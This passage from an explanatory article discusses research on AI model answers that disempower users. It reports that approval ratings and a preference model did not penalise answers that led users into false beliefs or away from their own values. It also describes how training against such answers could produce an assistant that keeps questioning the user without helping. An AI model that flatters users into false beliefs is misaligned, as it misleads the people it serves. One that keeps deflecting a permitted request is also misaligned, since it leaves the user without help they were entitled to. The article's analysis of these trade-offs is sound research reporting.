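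Their definition assumes that people have authentic values for their judgements to match, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would ask how anyone could identify these. Regret gives some evidence in the case of the drafted messages, but it can't show which of the smoker's conflicting wishes is the authentic one. The researchers say that deferring to someone isn't necessarily a problem. A person may have good reason to let a doctor or an assistant decide.

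Users' approval is a poor test of whether an assistant has served them well. Researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs up more often than average. So did conversations where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Approval was well below average only in conversations with signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, and those signs often included expressions of regret. The ratings don't show how the same users would have rated a different answer.

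In the same data, the share of conversations with potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. New models may have contributed, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed or become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

Developers often train assistants with a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. To test whether such a model would discourage the harmful answers, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit them. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used a preference model to choose among them. On these prompts, the chosen answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest.

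Penalising such answers more heavily would create a different risk. The study counts a response as disempowering if it directly answers someone who wants the assistant to make a value judgement for them, but not if it refuses or asks about the user's own values. An assistant trained to avoid all such direct answers could respond to the smoker's request by repeatedly asking what smoking means to them, which would leave them in full control of their values but without the cigarettes they wanted.
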